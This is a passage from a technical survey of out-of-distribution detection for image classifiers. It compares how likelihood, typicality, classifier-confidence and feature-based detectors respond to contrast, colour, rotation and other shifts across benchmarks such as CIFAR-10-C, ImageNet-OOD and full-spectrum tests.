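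To remove the influence of the volume term, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow in which that term is the same for every image, but the flow still assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. They attribute the gap in such flows to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model. Lowering an image's contrast about its own mean reduces the variance of its pixel values without changing their average, so this explanation implies that a lower-contrast photograph can have a higher likelihood than the original.

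A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a model predicts each pixel value xᵢ from its surroundings, using a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s:

log p(xᵢ) = −log s − (xᵢ − m)²/(2s²) + constant

Multiplying the contrast by a shrinks the prediction error xᵢ − m to a(xᵢ − m). If s stays fixed, the average log-likelihood rises by ½(1 − a²) per pixel value, or 0.54 bits at half contrast. If the model has learned that flat surroundings come with small errors, s shrinks by the same factor, and the rise is −log a, or exactly 1 bit at half contrast. For comparison, the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images was 1.07 bits.

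Measurements in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* agree with this account. They include results for Glow, a widely used flow, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. On the five contrast levels of CIFAR-10-C, from weakest to strongest, the AUROC of its likelihood score was 0.392, 0.209, 0.149, 0.088 and 0.022. At the strongest level, a low-contrast image received a lower likelihood than a clean one in only about 2% of random pairs.

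If these results carry over to increases in contrast, likelihood and classifier confidence miss opposite kinds of contrast shift. Harsh contrast should lower the likelihood, so that the image is flagged as out-of-distribution, but raise the MSP, so that the same image appears more in-distribution. Neither set of experiments tested this.

### CovariateFlow and the split between detail and coarse content

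*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* proposes CovariateFlow, a detector that models only the fine detail of an image. CovariateFlow blurs the image with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation one to get the coarse content x_L, then subtracts this from the original to get the detail, x_H = x − x_L. A flow then learns log p(x_H | x_L), the log-probability of the detail given the coarse content. The coarse content indicates where edges should lie and how much noise to expect in each area, so the flow does not have to learn what objects such as cats or lorries look like.

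The paper evaluates three scores from this flow. One is minus the log-likelihood ℓ. Another, which the paper calls typicality, is the length g of the gradient of ℓ with respect to the pixels. Training keeps this gradient small, so a steep one counts as unfamiliar. The combined score measures how far each quantity lies from its training average, in either direction:

S(x) = |ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ|/σ_ℓ + |g(x) − μ_g|/σ_g

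where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on ordinary images. The next table gives AUROC for lowered contrast. ImageNet200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, used here at 64 × 64 pixels.

| Test set and score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet200-C, likelihood | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet200-C, typicality | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.879 |
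| ImageNet200-C, combined | 0.879 | 0.897 | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10-C, likelihood | 0.312 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10-C, typicality | 0.633 | 0.776 | 0.819 | 0.858 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10-C, combined | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.839 | 0.901 | 0.959 |

On ImageNet200-C, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.009 even at the lowest severity, so it separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked nearly every pair of images in the wrong order. The combined score makes use of this separation because it also treats unusually high likelihood as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution. Its FPR95 fell from 23.7% at the lowest severity to 12.0% at the highest.

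The simplified model also accounts for the typicality results. The slope of log p(xᵢ) is −(xᵢ − m)/s². If s stays fixed, halving the contrast halves the slope, and the faded image would score as more familiar under typicality. If s also halves, the slope doubles. The measured AUROCs are above 0.5, which is consistent with a flow that predicts less detail where the coarse content is flat.

Contrast changes do not fit the paper's definition of covariate shift, in which the detail changes while the distribution of coarse content stays roughly the same. Because blurring is a weighted average, a contrast change about a grey level c turns the coarse content x_L into c + a(x_L − c) and the detail x_H into a·x_H. This scales the detail and the coarse variation around c by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. CovariateFlow still responds because likelihood and slope depend on the absolute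 size of the detail as well as on how well it matches the coarse content.

CovariateFlow's advantage over Glow, which used the same combined score on the whole image, depended on the test set. On ImageNet200-C, CovariateFlow outperformed Glow only at the two lowest of the five severity levels, with 0.879 against 0.800 at the lowest. Glow was ahead at the other three and had a slightly higher average over all five, at 0.927 against 0.914. On CIFAR-10-C, CovariateFlow was ahead at every level, by 0.16 to 0.19 at the middle three and by about 0.05 at the lowest and highest.

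Averaged over all 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the full CovariateFlow method reached a combined AUROC of 0.749. A version that modelled the whole image reached 0.678, and one that used only the detail reached 0.655. Discarding the coarse content lowered the score, so the full method's gain came from relating the detail to that content.

Severity levels do not correspond to the same contrast change across datasets. CovariateFlow detected the lowest level easily on ImageNet200-C but with difficulty on CIFAR-10-C, which could reflect a stronger change, larger images or a different training set. Without the contrast factors and classifier accuracy, neither shift can be called mild. CovariateFlow uses no classifier, so it suits an engineer who wants to know that the images have changed, but in a system that must accept every known class, an AUROC of 0.879 on slightly faded photographs would mean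 many false alarms.

### What the corrections to likelihood cost

Typicality corrects the response to low contrast at the expense of other changes. Another correction subtracts a measure of complexity:

S(x) = −log p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the length of the image file after compression, for example as a PNG. A faded photograph has a small compressed file, so the subtraction removes less from its score, which offsets its high likelihood. The covariate-shift paper tested this correction with a variational autoencoder, a generative model that encodes an image as a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. The table compares average AUROCs on CIFAR-10-C.

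| Score | Contrast | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 0.104 | 0.162 | 1.000 |
| CovariateFlow, typicality | 0.799 | 0.774 | 0.019 |
| CovariateFlow, combined | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.997 |
| Autoencoder with complexity correction | 0.804 | 0.691 | 0.109 |

Typicality and the complexity correction both detect faded images but fail on noise. Noise hardly compresses, so L(x) is large and the corrected score falls. The autoencoder's training also put more emphasis than usual on the features that matter for recognising objects, so the contrast result may not be due to the correction alone.

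The combined score avoids these failures but is less sensitive to small changes. On CIFAR-10-C at the lowest contrast level, its AUROC was 0.553, compared with 0.633 for typicality alone and 0.688 for likelihood if its sign had been reversed. Checking for deviations in both directions reduces sensitivity to a rise in scores, even when they are exactly normally distributed. If scores rise by half a standard deviation, the alarm rate increases from 5% to 12.6% with a one-sided threshold, but only to 7.9% with a two-sided one.

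An engineer who knows that the likely fault is fading, such as from a lens that gradually clouds over, can detect it earlier with a one-sided score, but needs the two-sided score if the fault can't be predicted. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* similarly recommends plain likelihood when noise is the only expected change and the combined score otherwise. Computing the gradient raised CovariateFlow's processing time from 22.5 to 59.6 milliseconds.

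### Brightness and colour saturation

CovariateFlow was less successful at detecting changes in brightness than changes in contrast. On ImageNet200-C, its combined AUROC was 0.587 at the lowest brightness level and between 0.534 and 0.546 at the other four, so brighter images were not easier to detect. On CIFAR-10-C, the AUROC increased with severity, but only from 0.506 to 0.680.

Another detector in the same study, an autoencoder, had almost the opposite results. It was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish real images from reconstructions, and its score combined the reconstruction error with the second network's output. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10-C brightness rose from 0.626 at the lowest level to 0.978 at the third and 1.000 at the fifth. On contrast it averaged 0.429, below chance. Brightness changes can therefore be detected, even though the six classifier-based detectors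 scored near chance on them. Those detectors use features and logits that a brightness change may barely affect, and this insensitivity is desirable if the goal is to accept known classes.

This autoencoder's average AUROC over all the ImageNet200-C corruptions was only 0.401, so it is not a general solution. For a camera whose exposure drifts, though, these results are a reason to test a brightness-sensitive score alongside a contrast-sensitive one.

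Across the five CIFAR-10-C saturation levels, CovariateFlow's likelihood score had AUROCs of 0.220, 0.164, 0.717, 0.916 and 0.967. The score was well below chance on the first two levels and well above it on the last two, so the average of 0.597, which suggests a weak detector, is misleading. Glow's likelihood followed the same pattern. This reversal makes sense if the early levels remove colour from the image and the later ones intensify it, since removing colour reduces variation between pixel values much as lowering contrast does.

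The saturation figures in Kozyra and Reinert's comparison, between 0.526 and 0.592, could hide a similar reversal. Separate results for reduced and increased saturation would show whether there is one.

### Sparse autoencoders and early layers

Most classifier-based scores use the last layers of the network. Training encourages these layers to ignore contrast and colour when they do not affect the class. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each of several layers of a frozen classifier, including earlier ones. Each autoencoder converts an activation vector into a list of features, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the list has 2,048 features, of which 128 remain active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two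 later ones.

The detector compares an image's sparse code z_l at each layer l with μ_l, the average code of training images from the predicted class. With the sign reversed so that higher means less familiar, the score is

S(x) = −(1/|L|) Σ_l cos(z_l, μ_l)

where L is the set of layers. On both ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, this score had the best average AUROC of the eight methods tested, for new classes and for covariate shift.

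Karmacharya and colleagues treat ImageNet-C as a single dataset, so their results do not show how well the method detects contrast or colour changes. Their comparison of layers is more informative. Corrupted images largely overlapped with ordinary ones in a two-dimensional map of the codes from the transformer's last layer. The two groups were easier to separate in maps of layers 4 and 7, where different corruption types also formed their own clusters. AUROC also peaked in earlier layers for ImageNet-C, but in the last layer for the paintings and sketches of ImageNet-R.

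Early layers therefore seem a promising place to look for photometric changes, but cosine similarity may be a poor measure of a pure loss of contrast because it ignores the length of the code. If fading an image shrank all of a layer's activations by the same factor, and the sparse autoencoder had no bias terms, the same k features would stay active and the score would not change. Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked best overall among the measures they tried. They suggest that the pattern of active features may matter more than their strength, but the information about contrast may be in the strength.

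### Colour inversion needs a separate test

CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet200-C and CIFAR-10-P do not include colour inversion, so the AUROCs above do not directly measure detection of negatives. The contrast results are no substitute, because inversion preserves the properties that explain why faded images have a high likelihood and why the complexity correction helps. It leaves the variance of the pixel values and the position of every edge unchanged, and a negative should compress about as well as the original.

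Inversion changes the average pixel value from M to 1 − M, so the size of the change depends on the image. A photograph's average might go from 0.45 to 0.55, while that of a white digit on a black background might go from 0.1 to 0.9. A detector that flags inverted digits may only be responding to the white background, and could fail to flag inverted photographs. Placing the digits on a mid-grey background, which inversion leaves unchanged, would remove most of the change in their average.

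Some models might detect inverted photographs through their noise. Noise in a photograph often depends on local brightness, and CovariateFlow learns this relation between detail and coarse content. If noise is strongest in the bright areas of the training images, inversion moves the strongest noise to the dark areas. The flow could then assign the image a low probability even though its edges look normal. This prediction is based on the model's design, and an experiment could test it by inverting images before and after removing their noise.

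It is uncertain whether inversion raises or lowers scores based on a classifier, because the scaling rule does not cover inverted images. A useful experiment would apply full inversion to digits and photographs separately, and record the classifier's accuracy along with each detector's alarm rate. Accuracy matters because, if the goal is to catch errors, high confidence in an inverted image is a missed alarm only when the label is wrong.

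## Tests in which transformed images must be accepted or rejected

Most of the AUROCs above compare altered photographs with clean ones, so flagging an altered image always counts as a success. A detector meant to accept every known class needs a different test, in which it must accept, for example, a photograph of an aeroplane turned sideways. It should still reject images from unfamiliar classes after they are transformed, such as a tilted or recoloured house number sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

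### Rotated aeroplanes in CIFAR-10-R

Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built CIFAR-10-R, a test set for checking whether detectors still accept a known class after its appearance changes. The detector learns from images of a single CIFAR-10 class. At test time it should accept new images of that class, including altered copies, and reject unaltered images of the other nine. The usual score is the average AUROC over ten such runs, one for each class.

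Five alterations produce 50,000 of the altered images: rotations of 90° and 270°, a flip, a crop that keeps 75% to 80% of the picture, and colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Another 950,000 come from 19 corruptions at five severities. The changes are often large. Khazaie and colleagues set all four jitter strengths to 0.5. In Torchvision, a common image library, this setting lets brightness rise or fall by up to half and hue shift to anywhere on the colour wheel.

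The right-angle rotations test orientation cleanly because they don't blur a square image or leave empty corners. Running older detectors on a million images would have taken too much computation, so Khazaie and colleagues tested four of them on one class, aeroplanes, and one change, a 90° rotation.

- DN2 measures the distance to the nearest training images, using features from a pretrained network.
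- PANDA also starts from pretrained features, but adapts them to the class it has to accept.
- FITYMI trains on artificial near-misses from a generative model.
- CSI learns partly by treating rotated copies of its training images as unfamiliar.

| Detector | AUROC, upright aeroplanes | AUROC, upright and rotated | Implied AUROC, rotated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FITYMI | 0.992 | 0.946 | 0.90 |
| PANDA | 0.875 | 0.760 | 0.65 |
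| DN2 | 0.831 | 0.663 | 0.50 |
| CSI | 0.898 | 0.521 | 0.14 |

If the test set holds one rotated copy of each upright aeroplane, the combined AUROC in the last column is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups. CSI's combined AUROC of 0.521 is close to chance because CSI ranks upright aeroplanes as more familiar than other classes in 90% of pairs, but rotated ones as less familiar in about 86%.

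Aeroplanes may not be typical. Khazaie and colleagues also scored all ten classes by the distance to the nearest training image in ViT-B/16's feature space. The five alterations together cut the AUROC for horses from 0.957 to 0.701, but for frogs only from 0.987 to 0.944. Photographs of horses nearly always show them upright, while frogs often appear from above and at many angles, so a rotated frog may be closer to a training image. This explanation is a guess, because the figures don't separate the effect of rotation from those of cropping and colour jitter.

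Khazaie and colleagues summarise the loss with a generalisability score, which is the AUROC with altered images minus the AUROC without them. A score of zero means that the alterations did not change the AUROC. In the aeroplane test, CSI scores −0.377 and FITYMI −0.046. A detector that guesses at random also scores zero, so the score is informative only alongside the two AUROCs.

### Model size and feature length

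Khazaie and colleagues computed the nearest-image distance using features from four networks pretrained on ImageNet, first raw and then scaled to length one. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after scaling, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Network | Ordinary test | Five alterations | 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.902 → 0.950 | 0.836 → 0.884 | 0.825 → 0.841 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.895 → 0.978 | 0.684 → 0.909 | 0.705 → 0.894 |
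| ViT-B/16 | 0.949 → 0.988 | 0.802 → 0.930 | 0.846 → 0.950 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.993 → 0.994 | 0.939 → 0.942 | 0.926 → 0.925 |

On raw features under the five alterations, the larger ViT-L/16 beat ViT-B/16 by 14 points, but the larger ResNet-152 trailed ResNet-50 by 15. The two ResNets were almost level on the ordinary test. Scaling the features, which discards only the length of the feature vector, raised ResNet-152 from 0.684 to 0.909, so much of its poor performance must have come from differences in length rather than direction.

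ViT-L/16 had little to gain from scaling, and its AUROC under corruptions fell slightly. ResNet-50's AUROC under corruptions rose from 0.825 to 0.841 with scaling, but its generalisability score worsened from −0.077 to −0.109 because its performance on the ordinary test improved by more. Choosing between the two versions of ResNet-50 by the generalisability score alone would therefore favour the unscaled one, which performs worse on both tests.

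On ImageNet-30-R, a similar set built from 30 ImageNet classes, the normalised networks lost less than half a point under either kind of change. That result is hard to carry over to a new application because the networks had already learned those 30 classes during pretraining. A detector for factory screws, for example, would not have that advantage.

### Full-spectrum benchmarks

Full-spectrum tests apply the same requirement to classifiers with many classes. Yang and colleagues introduced the idea with three benchmarks, one of which uses digits. A LeNet trained on MNIST must accept MNIST digits, 9,298 digits from the USPS collection and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN, while rejecting images such as the letters in the notMNIST dataset. MSP separated MNIST digits alone from the letters with an AUROC of 0.888, but this fell to 0.325 when the USPS and SVHN digits also had to be accepted.

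Only 22% of the images to be accepted come from MNIST, so the combined figure implies an AUROC of about 0.17 for the USPS digits and house numbers alone. This means the letter had a higher MSP score than the digit in about five of six pairs. The notMNIST letters, unlike the house numbers, have the same plain background as MNIST digits.

The ordinary version of the benchmark did not reveal this problem. Yang and colleagues scored its images using only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which describe style and contain hardly any information about shape. This score had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on all six unfamiliar datasets, so a detector can do almost perfectly on the ordinary test without being able to tell a digit from a letter.

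Their own detector, SEM, tries to subtract style from the score:

S(x) = −log p(h(x)) + log p(n(x))

Here h(x) is the vector of final features, n(x) holds the first-layer means and standard deviations, and a Gaussian mixture models each density. If style and content were independent, the subtraction would leave only the probability of the content. SEM reached 0.967 on the letters in the full-spectrum test.

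The subtraction can make SEM accept the images that should be easiest to reject. An image in a very strange style makes log p(n(x)) strongly negative, which lowers S and makes the image look familiar. The chest X-ray benchmark shows this drawback. SEM separated CT scans from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.113 for MSP, but on CIFAR-10 photographs its AUROC was only 0.525, below the 0.771 of the Mahalanobis distance.

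Zhang and colleagues extended the full-spectrum test to ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. The images to accept include the ordinary test set, ImageNet-V2, the paintings and sketches of ImageNet-R, and 10,000 images drawn evenly from 15 corruptions at five severities. The unfamiliar images are the same as in the standard test. On the two hardest unfamiliar datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors, and from 0.760 to 0.608 for MSP.

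MOS, a method that trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest drop in AUROC, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best combination, at 0.697, paired the detector SHE with a classifier trained on mixtures of distorted images. SHE scores an image by its similarity to stored feature patterns from the training classes. With ordinary training, SHE's AUROC was 0.612.

These ImageNet results are only indirect evidence about rotation and contrast. The pool contains no set of rotated, sheared or translated images, and contrast loss is one of the 15 corruptions. Zhang and colleagues also report a single AUROC for the whole pool, so a detector's score could drop ten points because it rejects sketches, even if it still accepts photographs with slightly reduced contrast.

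### Appearance against class in ImageNet-OOD

A drop in performance on a full-spectrum test shows that changes in appearance interfere with detection, but not whether detectors respond more to appearance than to class. Comparing the two requires unfamiliar classes photographed the same way as the familiar ones. Yang and colleagues at Princeton assembled such a set by hand, called ImageNet-OOD. Its 31,807 images from 637 classes all come from ImageNet-21K, which also includes the ordinary ImageNet classes. The team removed classes that overlap in meaning with ImageNet's, such as "frozen dessert" (ImageNet has "ice cream"), and classes that look the same, such as "viola" (ImageNet has "violin").

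They then divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R into 100 subsets each, sorted by distance to the closest ordinary ImageNet image, as measured by a separate network that had never trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, energy, ReAct and a feature-based method called ViM all gave higher AUROCs for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. MSP showed less of this tendency. However, the result depends on the distance measure. If the separate network understates differences in style relative to differences in class, two subsets at the same measured distance are not equally far from ImageNet.

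In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues applied seven detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Because these networks had learned nothing, a detector that responds only to learned content should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored heavily blurred photographs as less familiar than clean ones, and noisy photographs and ImageNet-R images as more familiar. Part of a detector's response to blur or noise can therefore come from how a network processes pixels before any training.

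The direct comparison is just as unfavourable. Averaged over 13 trained convolutional networks, every detector scored below chance when it had to accept ImageNet-R images and reject ImageNet-OOD images. MSP came closest at 0.480, while energy scored 0.389 and nearest neighbours 0.369. The detectors typically rated a painting of a known animal as more out-of-distribution than an ordinary photograph of something outside the classifier's training classes. Paintings are a drastic change, and the experiment does not show how large a milder change must be before it affects the scores more than a new class does.

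### Activation shaping and test-time prototypes

Newer methods have narrowed the gap. Activation shaping edits the features just before the last layer and then computes the energy as usual. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose RAS, which has no settings to tune. RAS keeps the order of an image's features by size but replaces their values. It sets the largest feature to the average largest value among training images, the second largest to the average second largest, and so on.

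In a ReLU network without bias terms, lowering contrast shrinks every feature by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the energy after RAS would not change. ASH, the older method that removes most features, has a variant that also enlarges the remaining features by a factor that depends only on their share of the total. Contrast doesn't affect that share, so the factor stays the same and the ASH energy would still change with contrast.

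On the ImageNet full-spectrum test, ASH nevertheless did better. The table gives average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets with a ResNet-50.

| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.840 | 0.667 |
| RAS | 0.866 | 0.703 |
| ASH | 0.897 | 0.763 |

Images with reduced contrast make up only a small part of the images to accept, so the theoretical advantage of RAS would hardly affect this average. Neither method solved the hard cases. On SSB-hard, ASH had a full-spectrum AUROC of 0.547 and RAS 0.515.

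ASH's lead also depends on the network. Its scaling factor is designed for non-negative features, and features are non-negative after a ReLU but not in most transformers. On the standard test with ViT-B/16, the scaling variant of ASH fell to 0.227, while RAS reached 0.815. The ResNet figures are therefore not a good reason to choose ASH for a transformer.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, drop the assumption that training images are the right standard of comparison. They consider a camera in fog, which fogs familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. Their method, DART, works on a stream of images in batches and keeps two prototypes, an average feature vector for images it takes to be known and another for images it takes to be unfamiliar. With d₁ as the distance to the known prototype and d₂ as the distance to the unfamiliar one, the score is

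S(x) = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

1. On the first batch, DART splits the images by MSP and averages the features of each group to form the prototypes.
2. On each later batch, it scores the images against the current prototypes and finds the threshold that best separates the scores into two groups.
3. It discards images far from their assigned prototype, averages the rest, and moves each prototype part of the way towards its new average.
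4. At intervals, it checks the prototypes against MSP and swaps them if they appear to have changed places.

DART does this at several layers and averages the scores, because noise and blur affect different layers. In one comparison, noise made known and unfamiliar images hard to tell apart in the later layers, while blur did so in the early ones.

Lee and colleagues applied 15 corruptions at the highest severity to both known and unfamiliar images. With an ImageNet classifier, DART had an average AUROC of 0.891 and an FPR95 of 19.2%. ODIN came next with 0.800 and 59.3%, and energy had an AUROC of 0.762. Detectors that rely on stored training features did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.378 for nearest neighbours and 0.263 for the single-layer Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the stored statistics and the corrupted images, but a mismatch alone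 would suggest an AUROC near 0.5. Values this far below 0.5 mean that corrupted known images usually ended up farther from the training data than corrupted unfamiliar ones.

DART lost part of its advantage with a CIFAR-100 classifier. OODD, an earlier adaptive method, had a higher AUROC (0.836 against 0.777), though DART had a slightly lower FPR95. DART works best when the unfamiliar images resemble one another. When Lee and colleagues mixed five unfamiliar datasets in the same stream, its AUROC fell to 0.681.

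In the main tests, half of every batch was unfamiliar, whereas a camera in use may record nothing unfamiliar for weeks. DART's threshold divides any batch in two, so if a batch contains only known objects, DART could build the "unfamiliar" prototype from the most unusual of them. Lee and colleagues report reliable tracking with as few as 1% unfamiliar images, provided the prototypes start well, but this result doesn't show what happens when there are none. AUROC cannot measure that case because it needs images from both groups. Every corruption was at its strongest, so the results show what adaptation can do in severe conditions, but not whether it is needed for a mild shift.

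### When the classifier would be wrong

All these tests require a detector to accept images of known classes, even when the classifier mislabels them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person labelling dogs would not call a blurry dog something new. They also repeat the argument that rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to generalise, but that argument holds only when the classifier would have labelled the image correctly. In their full-spectrum test, the standard ResNet-50 classified just 54% of the known-class images correctly, so a detector with a perfect score would accept them all, including the 46% that were mislabelled.

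When detectors are scored by correctness, those misclassified images must be rejected instead of accepted. Images of unseen classes must still be rejected, since any label the classifier gives them is wrong. Yang and colleagues computed AUROC both ways for the same detectors and networks, with ImageNet-OOD as the unseen classes. Each cell gives the AUROC when all images of known classes must be accepted, then the AUROC when only correctly classified images must be.

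| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 → 0.869 | 0.555 → 0.808 | 0.480 → 0.761 |
| Energy | 0.799 → 0.831 | 0.515 → 0.755 | 0.389 → 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 → 0.659 | 0.436 → 0.571 | 0.378 → 0.584 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 → 0.550 | 0.397 → 0.519 | 0.369 → 0.527 |

With the change, MSP goes from near chance to useful on altered images, because many of the flags that had been counted as mistakes were on images the classifier had misclassified. The two feature-distance scores stay close to chance on altered images, which means that much of their response to appearance has little to do with classification errors.

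The change also reverses some rankings. The largest logit, used as a score without the softmax, beats MSP by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet when the detector must accept all images of known classes, but loses by 2.8 points when it must accept only those classified correctly. Yang and colleagues examined individual images and found that both scores rank the unseen classes almost identically. The largest logit gains its lead by rating misclassified images of known classes as more familiar than MSP does, which helps when the detector must accept those images and hurts when it must reject them.

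Classifier correctness cannot always determine whether a detector should accept a transformed image. The detectors in the aeroplane experiment learned from one class and had no ten-class classifier behind them, so there are no predictions to mark as right or wrong. Whether CSI's rejection of sideways aeroplanes would protect a real system depends on whether that system's classifier recognises them. For mild shifts, the two ways of scoring should nearly agree, since few known images change groups when accuracy has barely fallen. The choice between them matters most for severe changes, which make up most of these benchmarks.

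### Altered house numbers that must stay rejected

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, altered the unfamiliar images instead. The familiar images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers or celebrity faces. For each unfamiliar image, Yoon and colleagues searched for the altered version that a given detector scored as most familiar, then computed AUROC from those worst cases. Affine alterations combined rotation, translation, scaling and shear, and colour alterations combined brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

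Seven of the 14 detectors performed almost equally well on unaltered house numbers, with AUROCs from 0.989 to 0.998, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.631 to 0.940 under the worst affine alterations. The table shows four of these seven. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to be unconfident on a separate set of unfamiliar images, and ATOM adds deliberately difficult examples to this kind of training.

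| Detector | House numbers, unaltered | Worst affine | Worst colour | Faces, unaltered | Worst affine | Worst colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.855 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.976 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.992 | 0.678 | 0.916 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.796 | 0.394 | 0.064 |

CSI did best on house numbers but worst on the rotated aeroplanes. Both results may occur because CSI treats rotation itself as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Rotation would then make it more likely to reject house numbers, as it should, but also aeroplanes, which it should accept. A high score on house numbers therefore doesn't support using CSI where known objects can appear at any angle.

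The Mahalanobis distance's performance fell most under colour changes, from 0.993 to 0.484 on house numbers. Low contrast is a plausible cause, since the detector tends to rate short feature vectors as familiar. Tuning may also have contributed, because some of this version's parameters were set using held-out images from the same unfamiliar dataset, which adapted it to house numbers in their usual colours.

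These figures are worst cases, each based on the lowest score over many possible alterations, so they don't estimate performance under a random mild shift. For example, if ordinary images have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and house numbers have scores with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, AUROC is 0.998. If each alteration adds an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to a house number's score, one alteration per image lowers AUROC only to 0.99. But the lowest score from 100 alterations is on average about 2.5 below the image's original score, and using these minima lowers the same detector's AUROC to roughly 0.84.

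The worst case also grows with the permitted range of angles and colours, since a wider range can only add more damaging alterations. "Mild" refers to the classifier's accuracy, so it has no clear meaning here, because a classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct answer for a house number. The test does not measure false alarms on altered known images.

An image's worst score cannot be higher than its score under a random alteration from the same range, so the worst-case AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC under random alterations, as long as the search finds the worst case. CSI's affine result on faces is 0.002 higher than its result on unaltered faces, which suggests sampling error or an incomplete search. Allowing for that, CSI's 0.992 is good evidence that random colour changes within the tested range would rarely make a house number pass as an animal or a vehicle. The 0.484 for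 Mahalanobis shows that damaging colour changes exist, but not how often a camera would produce one.

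## Building transformations into training and testing

In the tests with transformed images, the detector CSI rejected altered house numbers better than any other detector but was the worst at accepting sideways aeroplanes. Both results follow from how it is trained. Training can teach a network either to treat a rotated photograph like the upright one or to tell the two apart. Other methods leave the network unchanged and transform the image at test time.

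### Keeping the label or predicting the rotation

Ordinary augmentation randomly alters each training image, for example by cropping, mirroring or tilting it, and keeps the label. For an image x of class y, the loss becomes −log p_y(Tx), where T is the random alteration. This trains the network to predict y whatever the alteration. Where it succeeds, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) stays nearly as high on the altered image as on the original. That suits a detector meant to accept known classes, but the detector may miss a camera that has slipped out of position.

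Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, made a CIFAR-10 classifier recognise rotation as well. They gave the network a second output, which receives a copy of the image turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and predicts the angle. If R_r turns an image by r, and q_r is the probability that the second output gives to angle r, the training loss is

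L = −log p_y(x) − Σ_r log q_r(R_r x)

The angles need no human labels, because the software that rotates the image sets them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the task teaches the network about shape. A network can identify a zebra from its stripes alone, but the stripes don't show whether the animal is upside down.

At test time, the detector turns each image to all four angles and adds the average rotation loss to a measure of the classifier's confidence. With signs set so that higher means less familiar, the score is

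S(x) = −KL(U‖p(x)) − ¼ Σ_r log q_r(R_r x)

KL(U‖p) measures how far the class probabilities p are from the uniform distribution U. An unfamiliar object tends to raise the rotation part because the network has not learned the object's usual orientation.

Across eight unfamiliar datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.914 for MSP to 0.962, and the average FPR95 fell from 28.7% to 16.0%. FPR95 fell most on Textures, from 45.4% to 8.9%. On CIFAR-100, whose objects look much like CIFAR-10's, AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.909, but FPR95 fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%, so a user with a strict threshold would see little benefit.

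The extra task also made the classifier more robust to corrupted images. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, and its accuracy on the contrast corruption rose by 8.9 points, while its accuracy on clean images stayed about the same (95.5% against 94.7%). Learning to recognise one kind of shift can therefore make a classifier more robust to another.

The rotation part of the score can make a known object seem unfamiliar when it is turned. Suppose the second output gives 97% to the correct angle and 1% to each of the others. An upright cat then has an average rotation loss of −log 0.97 = 0.03. If the cat is on its side, every copy is a quarter turn away from the angle the detector assumes, and the average loss is −log 0.01 = 4.6. The other part of the score rises by only 3.8 when a ten-class classifier goes from 99% confidence to an even spread. A sideways cat correctly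 classified with 99% confidence would therefore score as less familiar than an upright object for which the classifier's probabilities are evenly spread.

A small tilt of 10°, however, may barely change the second output's loss, because that output has only four possible answers and 0° is by far the nearest. A detector trained on quarter turns therefore isn't necessarily sensitive to smaller rotations.

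### How CSI separates rotated copies

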